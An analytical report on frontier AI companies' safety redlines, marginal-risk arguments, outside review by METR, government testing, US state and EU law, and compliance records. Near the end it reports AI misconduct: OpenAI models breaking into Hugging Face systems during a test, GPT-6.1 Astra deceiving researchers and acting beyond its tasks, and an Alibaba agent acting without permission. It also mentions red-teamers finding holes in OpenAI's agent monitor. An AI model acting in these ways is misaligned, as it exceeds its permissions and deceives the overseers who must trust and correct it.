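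These conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's old footnote, and the public acknowledgement is especially useful. But a company can easily be more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards. If several companies adopted the same clause, a single reckless release could allow all of them to weaken their safeguards to just above that developer's.

Other companies have rough equivalents, such as Google's caveat about whether others adopt similar protocols. Meta's 2025 framework doesn't need a separate clause because its top level requires that a model "uniquely enable" an attack. On a strict reading, a Meta model drops below that level once a competitor's model enables the same attack.

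### Five developers who each add little

Many of these clauses depend on marginal risk, so every company could truthfully say that it adds little risk even as the total becomes very large.

Suppose that each year 100 novices want to build a weapon and can't do it without a model's help. One expert can build it without any model. Five developers sell equally capable models, and each developer's safeguards stop a given novice 40% of the time. A novice who fails with one model tries the next, and the safeguards fail independently of one another. With *n* models on the market, the expected number of novices who get help is

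100 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ).

| Models on the market | People able to build the weapon, including the expert | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 61 | 60 |
| 2 | 85 | 24 |
| 3 | 94.6 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 98.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 1.5 |

Any of the five companies can now truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the number of dangerous people by only about 1.5%. Yet if all five withdrew their models, the number would fall from 100 to 1. The five individual reductions add up to fewer than 8 people, so under this way of counting, more than 90 of the 99 people the models help are no company's responsibility.

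A fairer method would average each developer's contribution over all the orders in which the five could have entered the market. Because the developers are equal, each would then be responsible for about 20 people, a fifth of the total.

The table also shows that a model's marginal risk depends on the order in which companies release their models. The first company to release such a model adds 60 people and can't point to earlier releases to justify its own. When the fifth company releases the same model with the same safeguards, it seems almost harmless. A baseline fixed at some date avoids this problem.

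The example does support the companies on one important point: a company that improves its safeguards alone bears the full burden of doing so and prevents very little harm. Suppose one developer improves its safeguards so that they stop 90% of novices instead of 40%. The total falls only from 100.0 to 98.7, because almost everyone it turns away gets help elsewhere. If all five developers make the improvement, the total falls to 42.

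This depends on how persistent attackers are. If each novice tried only one model, chosen at random, the lone improvement would cut the number who get help from 60 to 50. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between trying one model and trying all five, because some will give up, or a company will report them to the police, before they have tried them all.

Anthropic has partly guarded against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Under these rules, the fifth developer could still release its model, but it would have to publish the total risk as well as its own 1.5%.

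### Should a company promise to stop alone?

Anthropic's argument against unconditional promises is structured much like the example. Catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. A promise to pause regardless of what others do could therefore make the world less safe.

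Risk does depend on every developer, but until a second one has a comparable model, the leader's decisions determine nearly all the risk from a new capability. Anthropic can reply that leads are short and that Appendix A already covers a clear lead. However, the appendix does so only for models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic alone had a model like Cedar, the hypothetical model that replaces a world-leading weapons specialist, its policy still wouldn't require a delay, although its argument about competitors would not yet apply.

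The claim that rivals would not slow down is a prediction, and a company's own conduct can affect whether it comes true. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If a strong promise encouraged imitation, a weaker one may too, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to cut their own commitments. OpenAI has also shown some restraint. It delayed Astra in August without waiting for anyone else to stop, and it has called for "collective action among frontier labs" to pace development.

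Karnofsky answers that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather everyone held back than no one did. A good example won't sway a company that simply wants to win. The Astra delay lasted only weeks, so it doesn't refute this, but it does suggest that companies can accept a short delay. Anthropic itself wrote in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

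If rivals won't slow down voluntarily, the obvious remedy is a law that makes all of them slow down. Karnofsky accepts that the industry can't keep risks low without regulation. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, because it is doing less than its own argument implies it should.

It is less clear that pausing alone would reduce a company's safety work much. A company that stops training a larger model can still study and sell its existing models, and move some of its researchers to safety work. Karnofsky replies that a pause would hurt the company in other ways. In today's political climate, he expects it would make the company look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a truce, so a company that drops back loses influence over any later agreement.

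Each side is right about a different length of pause. A company could probably pause for a month and lose very little. But people understood Anthropic's old policy to require, at its next level, protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky believed that this might mean pausing for years. Few companies would still be at the frontier after a pause that long. Anthropic's old promise was badly designed because it put no limit on the length of the pause, but that doesn't show that all unconditional promises are unwise.

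If declaring that a model has crossed a line would force a ruinous pause, everyone at the company has a reason to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His testimony is valuable because few insiders admit to such pressure. But the pressure is at least as good a reason to let someone else make the judgment as it is to remove the pause. Removing the pause makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest, and also makes the finding matter less.

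Anthropic objects that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them. An outside reviewer would still face ambiguous evidence, but would not lose revenue by deciding that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic could also have kept the old promise and publicly invoked the competitor clause when the time came. Karnofsky expects that this would have alarmed hardly anyone and would have taught other companies that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much its models added to the total risk. That temptation remains under the new policy, which still lets Anthropic justify a decision by marginal risk, though the board and the Trust must now agree.

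The collective action argument is a good reason not to promise an unlimited pause, but it is weak against smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval for models above a certain level of capability. A company could also promise to wait a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, between finding that a model has crossed a weapons threshold and releasing it. OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning about Astra to the release, so a leading developer can manage a wait of about that length, whatever its rivals are doing.

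## Who checks compliance and what a breach costs

A promise to wait 30 days before releasing a model restrains a company only if someone would notice if it waited only ten. The table lists who might notice, starting with people inside the company and moving outward, using Anthropic and OpenAI as examples.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can stop | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Nearly everything | Shares decisions with the chief executive | Anthropic |
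| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Test results and planned safeguards | Nothing alone, since leadership can override it | OpenAI |
| The board, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly what management reports | The board can stop anything; the Trust chooses some directors | The company pays directors; trustees should have no financial stake |
| Staff | Their own part of the work | Nothing directly | The company |
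| Outside reviewers such as METR | What the company agrees to show them | Nothing | Donors, in METR's case |
| American and British government testers | Models that companies submit, or have released | Nothing | Taxpayers |
| Press and public | Published documents and leaks | Nothing directly | Readers, advertisers and donors |

Only the company's executives and directors can stop a release. Everyone else has to persuade them, and relies on the company for much of the evidence.

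### Inside the company

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is also one of its co-founders. He can learn more about a model than any outsider, but he presumably owns a large stake in the company whose models he may have to hold back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less to gain from a release but knows much less about the models. It has the right to request outside reviews of risk reports, which helps it learn more.

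Staff are often best placed to spot a breach. An engineer who looked at the contractor platforms in 2025 could have discovered that Anthropic's biological classifiers weren't running, but a director reading a risk report could not have. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern about a violation, and the company promises to investigate it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a way to report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and to take complaints about the officer to the board.

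Such channels work only if the people who receive the reports act on them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, staff raised concerns but the process failed at the executive level, and the public then learned of it from a newspaper.

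### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented example of outside review. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it model access and free tokens. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so METR doesn't need company fees to survive.

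In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report covering automated research. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe in this area, but found that the report's evidence didn't show this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

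Anthropic's August risk report received two reviews on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. Still, one uncensored review gives readers little reassurance, because they would never have seen a review that Anthropic vetoed.

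On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

The largest review was already under way by then. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training data and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast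 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

That estimate bears on an Anthropic threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Anthropic had therefore not ruled out a factor of two, although its public wording suggested it had. In 2025, it had activated its ASL-3 protections because of this kind of doubt.

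METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What the redactions kept from readers

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's list of the subjects it couldn't discuss as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

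Without that material, readers have to judge mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic with only the public evidence could fairly conclude that the acceleration was well below two. METR responds that it has seen more evidence, but concedes that readers must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

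The missing analysis of bottlenecks also matters, because it would help show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the redacted material. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew one planned question, on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

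In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the laboratories, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR disclosed that it shared a research centre with some laboratory employees. In November it added that one member of the review team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that member's work.

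Gyges is right about authority. METR even noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. The charge of dependence is less consistent with what METR published, since METR called one report's evidence inadequate and suggested that another had missed a crossed threshold. On 10 November, five days after the reviews appeared, Anthropic wrote in its amended registration statement for investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". METR's work may have prompted this disclosure, or Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted to be careful before a share sale.

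Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra was writing about loss of control, but much the same holds for biology. An auditor could have found that Anthropic's classifiers weren't running on its contractor platforms, but can't check whether a model "significantly helps" a science graduate until somebody defines how much help counts as significant.

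The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR lists do not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biology, and with the consulting firm Accenture. A published review of the biological evidence would probably need heavier redaction, because some details could help attackers as well as competitors.

Reviewers can also attack a company's safeguards instead of reading its arguments. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

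### Government testers

AISI can test models that companies share with it and publish the results, as it did with Astra, but it can't block a release. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The centre assesses the models' capabilities and security before their public release.

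Outsiders can't tell how demanding federal testing is, because the administration kept its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. The framework came out of an executive order of 2 June 2026. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump on 9 September, asked for the framework to be made public. It is sensible to keep particular test questions on biology and hacking secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who gets tested and what happens after a bad result, because publishing those rules would not help an attacker.

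### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have capability thresholds for biology and hacking, are not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control:

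- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the people doing it.

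The companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.

The Accord thus requires controls and audits but sets no capability threshold. A company could pass every audit while raising or deleting its own threshold, because auditors check whether the controls work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so the Accord adds a commitment to monitor for cyber risks, but no required response if the monitoring finds a model like Astra.

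The Accord sets no penalty for a breach and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, Basu reports.

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, the auditors can check a company only against its own rules or rules they choose themselves. If the companies pay them, the auditors will also have a reason to please the companies,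 which METR doesn't have. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under professional rules and can lose their licences.

### California and New York

The Accord leaves compliance to conscience. California, New York and the European Union have made parts of it a legal duty.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
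| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the Code of Practice gives one way to comply | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |

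SB 53 has the most direct effect on redlines. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (statute quoted by METR). A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and at least one model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework.

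Suppose a company's framework says that a classifier will screen every product built on a model that can help novices make weapons, and the company then launches a product without one. Before 2026 this would only have broken a promise, but now it also violates SB 53. If the company first amends the framework to exempt the product, it breaks neither its promise nor the law. It doesn't need anyone's approval to amend the framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

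Whether a promise is legally binding also depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California, which covers cyberattacks, unlike its current Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy may fall outside the duty to comply, although a false statement about it could still create liability under other laws. The compliance document is therefore the first place to check whether a redline has legal force.

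The best-known dispute under SB 53 has not gone to court. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous, which suggests that vague drafting could protect a company in court. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a group that finds a breach can complain but can't bring the case itself.

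SB 53 helps staff more than it helps campaigners. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a legal redline, though a vague one. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed the ban, brought the text close to California's and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. There can be no cases under the Act until it takes effect in January.

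Federal law could still displace both statutes. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Canceling a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, so an executive order can't do it alone. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. CGTN (2026) reports that in late May 2026, Sacks was still calling for the removal of "bureaucratic hurdles" created by state legislatures. Because the question remains political, it is worth checking for new federal legislation before relying on either state law.

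### The European Code of Practice

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act binds any developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, whether or not it signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to these redlines.

The Code has stricter requirements for thresholds than SB 53 does. Signatories must define "measurable" tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A strict reading of "measurable" would rule out much of the wording in the companies' frameworks, including "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

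The Code requires companies to define a risk tier that their models have not yet reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such tier for cyberattacks, because Astra is at Critical, the highest one. To comply, OpenAI would need to add a higher tier somewhere, perhaps in its compliance document. The requirement is sensible, because a company whose model has reached its highest tier has no stated point at which it would do more.

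The AI Act also gives the Commission a power that none of the checks in the first table has: it can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Its powers to enforce these rules date only from August 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily it will use them.

### How large the penalties are

A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 53 minutes of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation equals a little over two and a half hours. The maximum European fine would be $300 million, or nearly eleven days of revenue.

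A company that delays a release keeps selling its older models, so it doesn't lose all its revenue during the delay. But if a month's delay cost this developer even 1% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $8 million, eight times California's maximum fine for one violation. California could count several violations in one episode. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity and expose internal documents, which would probably matter more to a large developer than the fine. Only the European penalty is large enough that it could outweigh the cost of delay by itself.

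### Customers and shareholders

American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and a published redline could be deceptive if it turns out to be false. But the deception has to matter to the customer. Few people choose a chatbot because of what its maker promised about pathogens, though a bank might well choose a supplier because of the supplier's security commitments. The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order.

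Securities law now gives Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, stronger reasons to be accurate. People who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial offerings, so Anthropic had a reason to word its prediction about future models carefully. As a listed company, it must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. A theft of model weights would almost certainly be material.

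Securities law lets investors recover what they lost on their shares if a company misled them about its redlines, but people harmed by a weapon would need a different claim. Shareholders also have no claim if a company weakens a redline and says so truthfully, and they might even welcome the change. Courts tend to treat vague assurances as sales talk, so a company can reduce its legal risk by making its promises less precise.

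### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

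The plaintiffs don't need to show that any company crossed its own redline, which makes their case much broader than a claim for a broken promise, and probably harder to win. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is suing over, so the nonprofits may meet it too. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry, which neither the state legislature nor Congress has chosen to do.

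The suit could affect what companies are willing to write even if it fails. In a redline, a developer admits that it considers some level of capability dangerous, and a plaintiff can quote that admission, so a cautious lawyer might advise saying less. Securities law gives a listed company a reason to say more, since omitting a known danger can also lead to liability. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

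## What the record shows about company behaviour

A company can keep a promise that doesn't affect its behaviour. Showing that a redline constrained a developer therefore requires a case where keeping the promise put the company at a disadvantage, evidence that the company kept it, and a reason to think the company would otherwise have acted differently.

The third is by far the hardest to find, because developers have other reasons to be careful. A model that helped someone release a pathogen would ruin its maker's reputation, and a model that accesses other people's computers without permission is a bad product. Laws in Europe and California now also give developers a reason for caution. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security, and similar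 restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. A developer that has held back a powerful model since then may have been as concerned about US government action as about following its own policy.

Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public even though no redline required it to and doing so presumably cost the company a good deal of revenue. So when another developer restricts a model that did cross a redline, the redline may not be the reason.

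### Three ways to grade a company

Researchers have mostly measured whether companies kept their promises, which is easier than measuring the effect of those promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had done what they promised the Biden administration. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the judgments, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

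*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the commitments in twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on any criterion its framework omits, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence of both policies and practices, which seven outside experts graded.

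| Study | What it grades | Size | Lowest and highest | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Publicly documented compliance | 16 companies, 30 indicators | Apple 13%, OpenAI 83% | Mean 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | 12 companies, 65 criteria | Cohere 8%, Anthropic 34% | Median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Policies and practices | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Mistral F (0.33), Anthropic C+ (2.66) | Median 0.88, a D− |

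OpenAI scored 83% in the first study and 33% in the second. The two scores are compatible because a company can keep most of its promises even if it promised much less than an airline regulator would want.

The details of the White House study are more informative than the totals. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented adversarial testing across all the dangers listed in the pledge, biology and hacking among them. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the study's summary and 23% in its table. (The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the table.)

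A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Companies may therefore appear more likely to keep profitable promises only because they publicise those promises more.

The study also found that the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign, and are weaker evidence that signing changed their behaviour.

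Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, so low scores were to be expected. But they calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more by copying what others have already written. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though Anthropic has since given up its veto over one METR team.

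The grades cover only what companies wrote. A developer could score well with a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch any dangerous model. The researchers all worked at SaferAI and disclose that this nonprofit helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute considers more than the companies' policy documents, but it still depends on what they disclose, and only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. The overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen since its previous index, and only Meta's had risen. The institute found that none of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. This is a serious gap because most biological thresholds concern how much a model helps a person.

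### Which signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline, the February 2025 summit in France. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025.

| When the first version appeared | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit of May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
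| Early 2025, around the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Nvidia |
| Not by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (Z.ai) |

Stelling and colleagues name all of the missing eight except IBM and Samsung. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that the eight include all three Chinese signatories.

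The third row of the table is the best evidence that a voluntary pledge changed anything. Seven very different companies published similar documents within a few weeks of one another. Any of them could have published a year earlier or later, so the timing is hard to explain without the deadline. But this is evidence only about publication, since a company can write a framework in a month without changing how it tests or releases a model.

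Some companies published on time but still fell short. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the sixteen original signatories, reported shortly after the deadline that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise.

The companies that published nothing seem to have suffered little for it. A few could argue that their models aren't frontier models under the pledge's definition. That argument is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute includes among the leading developers.

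### Late cards and quiet changes

A system card, or model card, is most useful on the day of release, but companies have sometimes published one late or not at all. OpenAI launched deep research, the tool it judged "on the cusp" of helping novices with biological threats, about three weeks before publishing its system card. Google had a similar delay of about three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, and explained that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

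These delays are minor if the company finished its tests before the launch and was merely slow to write them up, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

xAI's conduct in 2025 is more troubling. Its draft framework of February included specific capability thresholds and a promise to share evaluation results. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August, xAI published its final framework, which no longer contained them.

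xAI could answer that a draft binds nobody, and its reasons for removing the thresholds may have had nothing to do with Grok 4. Still, a reader who had relied on the February text would have expected the company to respond to those results, and the August text gave no sign that there had been anything to respond to. Other promises had softened too. The draft committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, while the final version said that it "may" do so.

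Google DeepMind loosened its framework the same year. Version 3.0 replaced version 2.0's two cyber thresholds, which had quantitative benchmarks, with a single, less specific one. It also no longer names the internal councils that would review decisions, and mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

Companies often don't report such changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared every public version of the twelve frameworks with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. On a strict standard, the companies failed to identify 64% of the material changes (95% interval 59% to 69%). On a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general class of commitment, they failed to identify 30%. An unreported change doesn't necessarily weaken a framework, but readers who rely on the changelog will miss it.

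Anthropic has admitted more lapses than most companies, including late tests in its policy's first year and a much more serious gap in its classifiers. This does not show that Anthropic breaks its promises more often than its rivals. Anthropic disclosed both lapses itself, and a company that audits itself less or publishes less will appear to have a cleaner record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of compliance are still limited and that no standardised external audits exist, so nobody can correct for these differences.

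### Break-ins during tests

The most alarming conduct of 2026 came before any release, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. OpenAI may not have broken a redline promise, because its framework required safeguards against misuse only from release, and safeguards against the model acting on its own only before a wide internal deployment. A test isn't obviously such a deployment. Checking every clause of the framework could therefore have turned up no clear breach and made the reader no safer.

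The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, weeks before the break-in. By then, OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins.

Staff may also have given earlier warnings. If the New York Times is right that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety concerns from staff, that is the closest thing in the record to direct evidence of how a company acts when caution is inconvenient, and it is unfavourable. Its relevance to the thresholds depends on what the warnings were about. If staff said that a model was near a threshold, executives ignored the process that the framework exists to provide. If staff were worried about the security of test environments in general, executives showed poor judgment on a matter that the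 thresholds hardly cover.

Such accidents also happen at companies without ambitious frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, which has none, had an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The institute's reviewers thought the company had handled it properly.

### The cancelled model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing a Wall Street Journal report). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

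This decision clearly had a cost. OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product in a crowded market, and did so in public.

It is less clear which promise OpenAI was keeping. The thresholds in its framework describe what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved. A model that can break into well-defended systems is much more dangerous if it also ignores its instructions, and OpenAI's framework does require safeguards against that combination. But "the bar" could equally have been an internal quality standard that appears in no published policy.

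OpenAI would also have had strong reasons to cancel the model without a published framework. Businesses buy agents to carry out instructions, and one that lies about its work and opens applications without permission would soon lose customers. The Hugging Face affair had happened only two months earlier, and OpenAI needed to avoid another. It also had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and smaller GPT-6 models the week before, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The cancellation is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but only weak evidence that a redline stopped this one.

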